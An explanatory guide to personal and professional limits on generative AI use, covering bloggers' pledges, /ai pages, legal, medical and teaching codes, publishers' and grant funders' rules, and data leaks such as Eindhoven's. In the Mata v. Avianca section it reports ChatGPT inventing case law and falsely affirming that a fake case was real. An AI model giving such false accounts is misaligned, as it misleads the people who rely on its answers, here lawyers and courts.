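# Setting limits on your own use of generative AI: personal rules, professional codes and whether they work

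## What a personal limit on AI use is

A personal limit on AI use is a rule that someone sets for themselves about when, how or for what they will use generative AI. Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or sound on request, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A few people refuse to use it at all, but many of those who publish their rules use it for some things and not for others. In *AI usage*, the writer and programmer Derek Sivers describes asking chatbots how to do unfamiliar things in code, but he never has them write the code. He also never lets them write anything under his name, including emails and comments.

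Such rules need explaining because, as of late 2026, the software often does its job very well. The strongest systems write fluent prose, carry out long tasks with little supervision and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. They still make mistakes, and a user who doesn't know the subject may miss them.

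Limits based on what the software did badly have therefore become outdated quickly. The data scientist hollymathnerd (2025) made it part of her personal ethic never to treat AI as capable of reasoning, and wrote that she wouldn't trust it to check the simplest proof. That reason no longer holds. Sivers writes his own sentences for a different reason: "It's the doing I want, not having it done." That reason still applies as models improve, though better models probably make the rule harder to keep.

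### Who sets the limit

Some limits are binding rules, which come from outside and can be enforced by a court, employer, professional body, publisher or course. For example, hollymathnerd's company has a short policy that lets staff use whatever AI they like, provided they keep company data secret and answer for the accuracy of the results. The company can discipline someone who leaks data. But hollymathnerd decided for herself whether to think of the software as a well-read assistant or an oracle, which the policy doesn't cover.

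Professional norms are looser and state what colleagues or clients expect, often with no penalty attached. The *AI Disclosure Policy for Experts* from the Science Media Centre, a New Zealand body that passes researchers' comments to journalists, shows how a norm can come close to a binding rule. The centre "strongly" prefers comments in the researcher's own words, and it asks researchers who use AI in drafting to disclose what the AI did. The preference is a norm, but the centre reserves the right to hold back comments that fall short of its editorial standards.

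Nobody else enforces a personal limit on AI use. It can be stricter than a binding rule, but it can't override one. An employee may decide to use less AI than the company permits, but believing that a tool is useful doesn't entitle them to paste in a client's file. People can also face pressure to use more AI. The programmer brandur uses AI frequently at work and argues that anyone who opts out will be doing the same job as their peers at a significant disadvantage. Someone in that position may have little choice about using AI in general but still have plenty of choice about particular uses.

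### Five forms a limit can take

The simplest kind of personal limit applies to a particular task. The blog Thing of Things' *AI use policy* allows AI for finding research papers but not for brainstorming posts, because the blogger prefers to work out ideas by arguing with people. A limit like this is easy to state, but tasks overlap, and a search for papers can turn into a conversation about what the post should argue.

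A limit by stage allows AI use only after a certain point in the work, usually after the person has made their own attempt. An early example is the last of the thirteen rules in numericcitizen's *My Personal Guiding Principles for Using AI Tools and Services*, which is to use AI "as a last resort". The rule leaves open how long a person should try without AI first.

Limits by tool restrict which AI software a person uses or how they use it. Andrew Heiss, who teaches and does research, writes in *AI usage* that he finds AI useful for code but worries about relying on it. He opens GitHub Copilot and Claude only in a web browser, never in the panel beside his code, and has switched off the autocomplete that would suggest lines as he types. He uses Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, only in separate projects with simulated data. These limits deliberately make AI less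 convenient to use. He has to set up some of them only once, which is an advantage over a rule he must remember each time, though software makers keep adding AI to programs that people already have.

A limit by information restricts what a person enters into an AI tool. numericcitizen treats every query as non-private and leaves out personal data, since the companies may use queries for training. This kind of limit is independent of the others, because someone could follow it and still let AI write everything they publish.

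The last form of limit applies to the published text. In *Blink if you're human*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight guarantees that "every word I post here is the product of me physically hitting keys", apart from quotations and labelled AI output. This still allows AI help with nearly everything that comes before the final wording. Dynomight lists eleven ways a writer might use AI and admits to eight of them at least sometimes, including asking for alternative phrasings and for advice on structure. The three excluded uses are pasting in a rephrased sentence verbatim, running a whole essay through AI to clean it up, and having AI draft the next section.

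A limit on output is the easiest of the five to explain to readers, but it can mislead them, because an essay with no AI-written words may still owe its argument to a chatbot. Percentages don't help much, since a writer can count the AI-written words in a text but can't measure how much of the thinking came from AI. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Not By AI*, noted a badge that websites could display if less than 10% of a text was AI output.

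Most real policies mix these forms. Dynomight gives a reason for setting the boundary in advance, whatever its form: people can easily slide from asking AI factual questions to having it find errors, then fix them, then write whole paragraphs, and each step is easy to justify at the time.

### How personal policies became public

The 2023 badge was an early attempt to label human work, and it met objections that later schemes have also faced. Members of the IndieWeb, a loose movement of people who run their own websites, argued about whether to mark their sites as free of AI. One member displayed a badge on his posts but used AI for the code that ran the site, so the group also had to ask what the badge covered. In *I Wrote This*, Jeremy Cherfas declined to add one. He agreed with another member who compared it to a "Does not contain cow poop" label on food, and said he would rather choose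 carefully whom to read.

In a post called "The /ai manifesto", Damola Morenikeji, a writer and social entrepreneur in Ibadan, Nigeria, proposed that site owners add a page at the address "/ai" saying how they use AI, or that they don't. This gives them more room to explain than a badge does. The idea fitted an existing custom of using standard addresses for personal pages, which Robb Knight lists in his guide, *slash pages*. They include "/now" for what a person is currently doing and "/chipotle" for their usual burrito order.

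The page spread from one blog to the next. By February 2025 the blogger romaintrm had picked it up from another blogger's post (*APPLYING THE '/AI MANIFESTO'*, 2025). zwindler's *AI manifesto* credits Morenikeji, by way of the programmer Cassidy Williams. Williams's site also prompted Ryan Palo to write such a page in October 2025, and Palo's post, *Does Your Site Need a /ai Page?* (2025), points readers to a public database of them.

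One commenter under Palo's post asked how a reader could know that the page was true, and Palo conceded that it was only another data point. A second commenter opened random entries in the database and found that some owners had already taken their pages down or folded them into a general "about" page. He said that most of the owners whose pages he had seen reported using no AI at all, so the exercise looked to him more like a "rebellious act" than a description of practice.

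A newer scheme is meant to make such claims easier to trust. In March 2026, foosel (2026) adopted human.json, a draft format by Beto Dealmeida. A site owner uses a small file to declare that a human wrote the site's contents and to vouch for other sites, and software can follow these vouches from site to site. The scheme still relies on people's word, but an owner who lies has to deceive acquaintances as well as strangers.

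Dynomight's essay warned bloggers that readers who keep discovering halfway through an essay that AI wrote it will read fewer essays, especially by writers they don't know. Fewer people will then write essays, the share of AI text will rise, and more readers will leave. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones stop paying for good ones. As a voluntary remedy, Dynomight proposes that writers who have chosen limits say so publicly. By default, writers may use AI however they like, and nobody should bully them into confessing, because that penalises only the honest.

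Writers could lie today with little risk, but Dynomight is counting on that risk to grow. AI detectors, which estimate whether AI wrote a text, will probably improve, and an old false promise would then be embarrassing evidence. That gives a writer with a reputation some reason to be truthful, but gives an anonymous newcomer little. Still, other bloggers took up the call. Thing of Things repeated the guarantee almost word for word and suggested naming it the Dynomight Pledge.

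These policies are good evidence of what limits people choose and why, but poor evidence of the effects of those limits, because the writers are mostly people who enjoy writing or programming, they report on themselves, and none of them measured anything.

### What a task is for, and how to measure an effect

A result task matters only for what it produces. A practice task is one that a person does at least partly to learn or maintain a skill. The same task can be either for different people. Checking an essay for weak arguments is a result task for an editor on deadline, who needs the faults found. It is a practice task for the blogger Jake Worth, who stopped giving it to ChatGPT because he wants to keep learning to do it himself. For Leonardo Uieda, nearly everything is practice, including cooking, and AI would take away the steady improvement he can see when he looks back.

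People make such choices because they worry about deskilling, the loss of an ability through disuse. Detecting it requires measuring unaided performance, or how well someone does a task without AI, because using AI may mask the loss.

The best evidence comes from randomized trials. If chance decides who gets a chatbot, the two groups should be alike on average in talent, diligence and everything else, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the chatbot. They can't do this by simply comparing users with non-users, because weaker students might be more likely to turn to AI.

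Trials use different tests, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. If scores on a test follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and an SD of 10, about two thirds of people score between 50 and 70. An effect of 0.2 SD is then 2 points, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to ahead of about 58% of it.

Suppose students with a chatbot average 68 on a practice exercise and students without one average 60, a gain of 0.8 SD. A week later, both groups take a similar test without AI, and the chatbot group averages 58 while the other group averages 60, a loss of 0.2 SD. Both numbers would be correct, but the first matters for a result task and the second for a practice task.

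Trials must also be large to detect small effects. With 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 2 points or more, in either direction, about one time in six. A trial needs nearly 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point effect.

### Limits set by others and limits set for oneself

Most of the relevant experiments test access to AI, or instructions given by someone else. A teacher may withhold the chatbot, or give students one with a guardrail, a setting that makes it withhold some kinds of help, such as full solutions. Students can't reverse either decision, but someone who sets a personal limit can drop it at any time, including the night before a deadline.

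For that reason, a trial in which a guardrail improves learning shows that less help of a certain kind was good for the students who got it. It doesn't show whether people who set themselves the same limit will keep to it. Psychologists have studied two methods that may help. An if-then plan, or implementation intention, ties an action to a situation, such as "if I have been stuck for 30 minutes, I will ask for a hint". A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that makes breaking one's own rule harder or penalizes it. Heiss's disabled autocomplete is a mild example.

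People who choose their own limit may instead follow it more faithfully than students follow a rule they resent, since they presumably believe in it. But they already differ from writers who set no limit, so comparing the two groups would mostly measure those existing differences. A fair test would ask a randomly chosen half of a group to write their own limits, then track both halves.

### The decisions, in order

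Someone setting a limit on their own AI use has nine things to decide. Binding rules come first because they remove options, and the purpose of a task comes before how AI may help with it.

1. What do the rules of my profession already require or forbid?
2. What do the places where I publish require?
3. Within those rules, will I use generative AI at all?
4. Is this task for the result or for practice?
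5. Do my readers have a claim to my own words?
6. While I am learning something, what kind of help may AI give, and when?
7. What must I check in its output, and what will I disclose?
8. How do I word the limit so that I can keep it?
9. How will I find out whether it changes anything?

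## Check the rules of your profession: law, medicine, psychology and teaching

Professionals who serve clients, patients or pupils must know their work, keep confidences, tell the truth and supervise their assistants. Most professional bodies that have written about generative AI apply these existing duties to it, so a member who knows the old rules can guess most of the new ones. The few additions are mainly about consent and record-keeping.

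A document's force depends on who issued it. Courts can fine a lawyer who breaks their rules, and licensing bodies can stop a doctor or psychologist from practising. Voluntary associations can't do either, but their guidance still matters to someone setting a personal limit, because a court or regulator may consult it when deciding what a careful member would have done.

### Lawyers and judges

For American lawyers the main text is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued on 29 July 2024. It interprets the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. The ABA is a voluntary association, and each state disciplines lawyers under its own version of those rules, so lawyers need to check the version where they practise. 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA's Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice* explains each of the opinion's six areas of guidance. Briefpoint,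 a legal-software vendor, has also published a summary.

| Existing duty | What it means for a lawyer who uses generative AI |
| --- | --- |
| Competence | Understand reasonably well what the particular tool can and can't do, and check its output as closely as the task demands |
| Confidentiality | Get the client's informed consent before entering case information into a tool that learns from what users enter |
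| Communication | Tell the client about AI use if the client asks, or if it affects the fee or an important decision in the case |
| Honesty towards courts | Review every submission for errors and invented authorities |
| Supervision | If managing others, set a clear policy and make sure staff get training |
| Reasonable fees | Bill only for the time actually spent, including time spent using the tool |

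The consent requirement comes closest to a new duty. Lawyers routinely store client files with outside companies without asking each client first. But the ABA says they need a client's consent before entering that client's information into an AI tool that learns from its users, because the information could resurface in an answer to somebody else. A standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough, and the lawyer has to explain the risk.

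Under the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer who charges by the hour and uses AI to finish a five-hour job in one hour can bill for only one hour. The opinion also warns that an unchanged flat fee may be unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* approves of much of the opinion but says it "misfires" on fees. The flat-fee warning is harder to defend than the hourly rule. A client who agrees to a fixed price is paying for a result, and the lawyer bears the loss when the work overruns, so it seems odd that the lawyer should have to hand back the savings when the work goes faster.

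Judges in England and Wales have more detailed instructions, in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). These also apply to clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff. The firmest rule is that nobody may enter anything into a public chatbot that isn't already public, and they should treat whatever they type as "published to all the world". Judges must check any information from an AI tool before relying on it, and must read the underlying documents themselves.

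Within those limits, the judiciary considers AI potentially useful for summarising long texts, preparing presentations and handling emails and memoranda. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, or for legal research that the judge can't verify independently. Judges generally don't have to tell the parties that they used AI in preparation. The guidance sets no penalties of its own and relies on the principle that judges are personally responsible for whatever is issued in their name.

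The advice on legal analysis has a weak basis. The judiciary justified it in October 2025 by saying that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning", and models have improved a great deal since then. The rule about reading the documents has a better basis, because people who bring a case to court are entitled to have a judge consider their evidence, however good a machine's summary might be.

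### Fabricated citations in court

*Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023, is the leading example of what happens to lawyers who neglect their duty to check AI output. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart injured his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as filed too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for earlier cases to support a reply. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting brief without reading the cases it cited.

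Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of the cases Mata's lawyers had cited. When Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, they filed what looked like extracts from the decisions, but ChatGPT had made those up too. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was yes. He told the court he hadn't known that the software could invent cases.

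Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also made them write to their client and to each real judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He punished the lawyers for signing a brief without checking the law in it, which federal court rules had forbidden long before ChatGPT, and for standing by the cases after their opponent and the court had questioned them. Castel made clear that he would have seen the matter differently if they had admitted the problem early. So a lawyer's personal rule should be to open every cited authority in a reliable legal database before filing, and to tell the court at once if a false one gets through.

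Some courts have since written the duty to check citations into their rules. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), one US state (Florida, judging by the docket number) now requires lawyers to state in their filings that the authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited", which they already had to make sure of.

Paying for a specialist legal tool doesn't remove the duty. The library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research systems gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time, even though the systems looked up real documents first. Newer systems may well do better, but a lawyer can't tell from an average error rate whether a particular citation is sound.

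Penalties vary widely. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, in June 2025, the High Court in London set out what an English court can do to a lawyer who cites fake cases. The mildest options are to admonish the lawyer publicly or order them to pay costs. The court can also refer them to their regulator, start contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, call in the police. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, includes examples from both ends of the range. In a case it dates to 18 November 2025, a Canadian tribunal only declined to consider a statute that didn't exist. The database records that a day earlier, a lawyer who had cited one fabricated case and misrepresented others before a British tribunal was referred to the bar's disciplinary authorities. It lists ten fabrications for *Mata*.

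In 2023, Simon Willison thought the publicity around *Mata* would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Willison (2025) called that naive. By then the database held 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from the month he was writing, and the count rose quickly afterwards.

| When | Cases in the database | Who reported the count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | 116 | Willison |
| Late December 2025 | about 712 | Bloomberg Government |
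| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | TinyApps |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that about 90% of the decisions in the December count dated from 2025. The June figure comes from TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The latest figure, October's, comes from Vaquill, another legal-technology vendor, which found that 1,492 of the cases were American.

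The database is still growing, but no longer at an increasing rate. It gained about five cases a day both from late December to early June and from then until October. *AI Hallucinations Are Exploding In U.S. Courts, New Study Finds*, thenote.app's summary of a separate US count, shows a similar pattern. Documented errors rose from 25 in early 2025 to 249 in the last quarter of that year, then stayed at about that level in the first quarter of 2026.

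These numbers can't give us an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings AI has helped to write. The 2,184 cases would be about one in 460 if there were a million such filings, and about one in 4,600 if there were ten million. The count is also incomplete. As The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* points out, the database includes only cases that ended in a ruling or disciplinary action. It misses fakes that nobody noticed and those that lawyers withdrew before a judge had to deal with them. It may also include some cases where AI wasn't to blame, since Charlotin sometimes has to infer that a party used it. The increase in 2025 probably reflects a combination of more use of AI, more suspicious judges and more people sending cases to Charlotin.

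Many of the people in Charlotin's database aren't lawyers. More than 60% of the incidents in the separate US count involved people representing themselves, who have no professional code to follow. If the same share held for the American cases in the database, lawyers would account for fewer than 600 of them, in a country with roughly 1.3 million lawyers. An analyst at Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, left out people representing themselves when studying the American cases and still warned that the sample was out of date almost immediately.

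The count shows that false AI citations still reach judges more than three years after *Mata*, though it doesn't measure how likely an unchecked AI citation is to be false. That these citations still get through is probably reason enough for a lawyer to check every one, since looking up a case takes minutes and a disciplinary referral can damage a career.

### Doctors, psychologists and teachers

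The American Medical Association addressed much of its 2024 policy on AI to developers, hospitals, insurers and governments. It wants AI use disclosed and documented when it directly affects a patient's care, a medical decision or the medical record, and it wants health organisations to set policies before they adopt generative AI. The policy offers individual doctors little guidance on whether to ask a chatbot about a difficult case.

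In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, recommended holding doctors responsible for how they respond to AI software's advice. Doctors who follow the advice should be able to justify it on medical grounds, and those who depart from it should record why. Justifying a decision medically is ordinary competence, but the recording requirement is newer, because a doctor who asks the software may later have to explain rejecting its advice. State boards choose whether to adopt these recommendations, but they can discipline doctors for substandard care whether or not AI played a part.

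The American Psychological Association issued ethical guidance on AI in June 2025 for psychologists who treat patients. It builds on the duty to obtain informed consent. For example, a psychologist who wants software to transcribe and summarise therapy sessions should explain to the patient what the tool does and its benefits and risks. The psychologist should also protect the data, look out for bias, check the output and make the professional judgments themselves. The guidance is advisory, but it draws on the association's Ethics Code, which the association can enforce against members, and state licensing boards have their own rules on consent and confidentiality.

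England's Department for Education allows teachers to use generative AI, for instance to plan lessons and prepare materials, but its 2025 policy recommends keeping personal data out of such tools. If a school considers using personal data unavoidable, it has to comply with data-protection law. The person who produces a document, and the school, remain responsible for its quality whatever tools they used. Pupils own the copyright in their original work, so a school mustn't let a company train AI on it without permission, which for younger pupils means asking a parent. A teacher who removes the name from an essay before pasting it into a chatbot may protect the pupil's privacy but still break this rule.

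Most of these rules concern clients, patients or students. They leave professionals largely free to decide which tasks to keep doing without AI, even though doctors, for example, can lose skills they stop using.

### Confidential information: the Eindhoven case

A lawyer can correct a false citation but may be unable to get confidential information back. The Dutch city of Eindhoven had this problem in autumn 2025, after council workers put files about residents and colleagues into ChatGPT and other public AI tools. The files included CVs, internal reports and documents about young people's welfare, and most belonged to the care and support departments. The broadcaster Omroep Brabant reported that the council discovered the leak by checking a sample of its outgoing data traffic. On 23 October 2025 the council notified the national data-protection authority and banned public AI websites for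 its staff. Illingworth's *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* brings together the Dutch news reports.

The council couldn't establish how much staff had uploaded. In June 2026 the national broadcaster NOS reported more than 1,000 documents in a single month. The council had asked OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to delete the files, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed that it had. The uploads were a breach of confidence even if nobody read the documents, because staff gave the data to an outside company without permission, however useful the answers were.

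Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, attributes the leak to ignorance and convenience rather than malice, which makes it a mistake that other well-meaning professionals are likely to make. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the Dutch data-protection authority had already warned of an increase in such breaches. In one of them, an employee of a medical practice had entered patients' data into a chatbot. Medical staff know that patient records are confidential, but someone who thinks of a chatbot as a kind of word processor may not think of pasting in a record as sharing it.

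An employer's contract with an AI company can also make a use acceptable that would be a breach on an employee's own account, because AI companies may handle data from the two kinds of account differently. OpenAI may train its models on what people enter into personal ChatGPT accounts unless they turn that setting off, but it doesn't train on data from business accounts by default. Google has people review some of the chats in its personal Gemini app and keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years.

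But a safe account doesn't make a conversation private. Illingworth uses Microsoft's Copilot at his university and notes that it stores his questions and its answers, and that administrators can search them. He suggests that before pasting anything in, people ask whether the rules allow it and whether it would look bad in an audit. He never uploads personal information about a pupil, patient, client or colleague to any AI tool, which is a stricter limit than most employers set.

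Professions can also have opposite rules about keeping chat records. The English judiciary tells judges to switch off chat history in public chatbots where they can, to protect confidential information. Dutch officials may get into legal trouble for deleting their chats. Hartholt (2026), in *Ook ChatGPT-gesprekken van ambtenaren kunnen openbaar worden via Woo*, reported that chats used in preparing policy may have to be made public under the Woo, the Dutch open-government act.

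### Teachers who drew their own lines

Many workplaces had generative AI before they had rules for it. *Relief or displacement?* (Dangol, Bowers and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 teachers from a large American school district in spring 2025. The district had given its teachers MagicSchool, an AI platform for schools, and encouraged them to experiment, but it had no formal policy on AI in the classroom. The teachers had to work out their own limits, so this is one of the few studies of personal limits rather than imposed ones.

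Many of the limits protected the teacher's own judgment. One teacher thought it unacceptable to use an AI lesson plan unread. Another let AI draft test questions and feedback as "a starting point", but edited them and graded the writing personally. A third rewrote messages so that they would still sound like her. She had reason to worry about this, since a colleague in the district recalled realising from a change in her principal's style that he was using AI.

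Other limits protected pupils' data. A science and social studies teacher who sometimes used AI to help with grading pasted in only the text of the assignment, leaving out the pupil's name, personal details and drawings. He couldn't simply scan and upload a page, so he sometimes found it easier to do the grading himself. Another teacher prepared for meetings about pupils with special needs by entering test scores into Gemini without names and asking what strengths they showed. This is much safer than uploading the full report, but an unusual set of scores could still identify a child to someone who knew the school. The essays that the first teacher pasted in might also mention a pupil's family.

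One teacher also did all her AI work through her school account, so that the district could inspect everything and see that she had behaved properly. This is the reverse of Illingworth's worry about audits, and it depends on the record containing nothing she'd be ashamed of.

The study doesn't show how common such limits are, because the district's director of educational technology sent out the invitations and the teachers who replied may have been unusually interested in AI. The researchers also relied on interviews of about an hour and didn't observe the teachers at work, so they couldn't check whether a teacher who removes every name in September is still as careful in June, with 120 essays to grade.

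### Are the codes too vague?

Several of the teachers wanted more guidance. One said that people would feel safer if they knew the district's rules. Another complained that the message amounted to "go explore it", which suited some colleagues but not those who needed boundaries. Hartholt found a similar gap in Dutch government, where existing law largely covers officials' chats but practical guidelines are missing. Lawyers could make a similar complaint about Opinion 512. It requires a "reasonable" understanding of the tool and a degree of checking that depends on the task, so a lawyer with an AI summary of a 3,000-page bundle may be unsure how many of the pages to read.

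The usual reply is that detailed rules soon become outdated. The English judiciary first issued its guidance in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025 and again in October. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) describes the quick replacement as a sign of how fast AI is developing. The April version from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary had a separate section on Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which was gone by October. The ABA also expected to have to update its opinion, as 2Civility notes.

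Both sides are partly right, because they are thinking of different kinds of detail. Statements about what the software can do, which products are safe and how companies handle data go out of date quickly. Instructions about what the professional must do can be just as exact and last much longer. The new state court rule on citations, for example, doesn't mention any product or make any claim about how often AI is wrong, and a lawyer can tell immediately whether a filing complies. "Never enter a pupil's name" is equally clear. Professional bodies could write more rules of this kind, and fear that they will become outdated isn't a good reason not to.

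No professional body can decide in advance how closely to check every summary, because that depends on what the reader will do with it. A lawyer might decide to read in full every document that a summary relies on for a disputed fact, and to spot-check the rest. The ABA doesn't require exactly that, but it leaves lawyers to set this kind of standard themselves, which is easier to do before a deadline is close.

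## Check the rules where you publish: research, journalism, books and software

Unlike a professional code, which covers all of a member's work, a publisher's rules apply only to work sent to that publisher. In one month a scientist might submit a paper to a journal, a grant application to a charity and an opinion piece to a newspaper, each with a different rule on AI. Breaking one can lead to a rejected paper, a lost grant or public embarrassment. It is best to read the rules before starting to write, because nobody can remove AI's help from a finished text.

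### Why AI can't be an author

Research publishers disagree about many uses of AI, but they agree that it can't be an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says in *Use of AI by Authors* that a chatbot can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality.

Readers can see from the names on a paper who is responsible for it. If someone finds an error, the authors have to explain it, correct it or withdraw the paper, and an author who invented data may lose their job. A chatbot can't take on these responsibilities, and no journal can punish it. The publisher Springer Nature adds in *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* that AI tools have no legal status.

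This argument doesn't depend on how good the software is. A chatbot that supplied a paper's central idea would have no claim to be an author, although a person who did the same would have a strong one. Because a list of authors also shows who deserves credit, the rule can lead readers to credit the humans with an idea they didn't have. To address this, journals require authors to say which tool they used and what for, and ICMJE warns that hiding this use may count as misconduct. ICMJE also refuses to accept AI output as a primary source, presumably because a reader who followed the citation would find nobody responsible for the claim.

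But accountability doesn't explain why some publishers ban AI drafting, because people can answer for words they didn't write, as politicians do for their speechwriters' words. The Washington Times' *AI Policy* allows AI to draft articles and Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* (2026) forbids it, yet both publications hold their human staff responsible for everything they publish. Publishers that ban AI drafting need a further reason, which varies by field.

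### Research papers

The medical editors worry most about the reliability of the scientific record. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* warns that AI can produce "authoritative-sounding output" that is wrong, incomplete or biased, and doctors may act on what they read in a journal. ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026 but still sets no limit on how much of a paper AI may write. Its *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* describes spelling and grammar correction as generally acceptable and asks editors to judge AI-generated content in the context of the work. Authors therefore need to read a journal's own policy to find out whether it will accept an AI-drafted introduction.

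Springer Nature, which publishes thousands of journals, has a more detailed scheme. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), dated August 2026, sorts uses of AI by risk and gives each level a colour:

- Green uses help with expression or organisation and add no new intellectual content. Examples are polishing language, suggesting a structure and removing duplicate data.
- Amber uses may influence how the author interprets or presents the research. Examples are comparing results with earlier studies, recommending a statistical test and extensive copy editing. Springer Nature permits them if a human checks the output and the author discloses the use.
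- Red uses aren't allowed. They include inventing data or citations, and presenting AI-generated hypotheses or conclusions as a human's own.

The boundary between green and amber isn't sharp. Comparing methods is green and suggesting one is amber, but a chatbot asked to compare two statistical tests may well recommend a third. Since both levels are permitted, an author who is unsure can treat the task as amber, check the output and disclose the AI use.

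The red level is harder to interpret. It forbids using AI to generate "core research reasoning without disclosure", which suggests that disclosure might make this acceptable. But one of the publisher's principles is that AI mustn't determine conclusions. A researcher whose main result came from an AI system can't tell from the scheme whether declaring it is enough, and should ask the editor before submitting. Now that AI can do original research, journals will probably have to make this clearer.

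Authors who learned Springer Nature's earlier rules may also break the current ones without noticing. Authors didn't need to declare AI-assisted copy editing under an older policy page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, but the current guidance tells them to.

Springer Nature has a much stricter rule for images than for text. It generally refuses AI-generated images, including scientific diagrams and cartoons, citing copyright law and publication ethics. The rule does not cover tables, flow charts or simple graphs.

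### Grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, tightened its rules for applications due from 25 September 2025. It won't consider an application if AI substantially developed it or any section of it, because it doesn't regard such work as the applicant's original ideas (*Apply Responsibly*, 2025). Applicants may still use AI in limited ways to reduce their paperwork. The same policy limits each lead researcher to six applications a year.

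The cap protects reviewers' time. *NIH to reject research applications written by AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that AI tools let some researchers file more than 40 applications in one round. But only 1.3% of applicants in 2024 submitted more than six.

NIH's cap on the number of applications is a better rule than its ban on applications "substantially developed" by AI. The cap is easy to check and limits reviewers' workload whether or not AI wrote the text, while deciding what counts as "substantially developed" takes judgment. NIH's originality argument for the ban is also weak, because a researcher can have an original idea and let AI write it up, or write up an unoriginal one without AI. But ignoring the ban is risky, since NIH uses AI detectors and may take back a grant. Some universities add their own check. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH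 Applications* requires researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, to certify that AI didn't substantially develop any section. The safest course is for applicants to write the scientific sections themselves and use AI only for chores such as formatting.

Britain's main research funders allow much more. The Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, revised in June 2026, lets applicants use AI to help with ideas, hypotheses, data analysis, code and the abstract. Applicants mustn't have it generate an application, or a section of one, "without human involvement". That rule is easy to meet, since someone who edits an AI draft has been involved.

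One member of the group, the charity Wellcome, requires applicants to declare only some uses of generative AI. Under its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*, they must declare help with hypotheses or analysis, but not with translation, improving their English or reducing the word count. Wellcome promises not to consider these declarations when it assesses the application, which removes a reason to hide such uses. A researcher who developed a hypothesis with a chatbot can tell Wellcome so without hurting the application, but would be taking a risk by sending the same text to NIH.

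### Reviewing other people's work

Research bodies are usually stricter about using AI for reviewing than for writing. A manuscript or grant application is confidential, and an editor or funder chooses reviewers for their own expertise. NIH forbids its reviewers to use AI for their critiques. Wellcome bars its reviewers from entering any part of an application into a generative AI tool but lets them use one for side tasks, such as checking whether the research has already been done. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*, each journal decides, and reviewers should ask permission if the journal has no stated policy.

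Springer Nature has loosened its rules for reviewers. Its earlier page, *AI use by peer reviewers*, gave two reasons for restrictions: AI can produce false or outdated information, and manuscripts are confidential. Springer Nature now lets reviewers use tools that are secure or approved by their institution, and enter some of the manuscript if the tool's privacy terms allow it. They still can't use a public chatbot. Springer Nature also warns that some AI detectors keep uploaded texts and train on them, so a reviewer who pastes a paper into a detector to check whether AI wrote it may breach confidentiality.

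Secure software can keep a manuscript confidential, but it doesn't ensure that the editor gets the reviewer's own judgment. The *AI policy* of the Open Library of Humanities, an academic journal publisher, addresses this by letting reviewers use AI for phrasing and grammar but not to summarise an article they haven't read in full. Reviewers for any journal could adopt this as a personal limit. Many already have little choice about limiting their AI use, and large machine-learning conferences have begun to penalise reviewers who break their AI rules.

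### Newspapers and magazines

In November 2023 the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders and its partners published the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, a set of ten principles for media organisations. Under the charter, outlets should, among other things, put human agency first, have AI systems independently evaluated before use and remain accountable for whatever they publish. WAN-IFRA (2023), an association of news publishers, took part in discussions on the charter but declined to endorse the final version because of concerns among publishers. The charter isn't binding, and it's too general to settle whether a reporter may use a chatbot to fix a paragraph, which depends on the newsroom.

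The Stanford Daily, a student newspaper, has one of the strictest policies. Its *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) prohibits using AI to draft articles, create images, write crossword clues or edit text, including with the grammar and style checker Grammarly. Under the policy, including AI-generated text without telling editors counts as plagiarism. All staff sign the policy when they join, and the paper won't publish work that breaks it. Reporters may still use AI to search the web, extract data from documents and write code for data analysis, as long as they check the results and keep confidential sources out of the AI tools.

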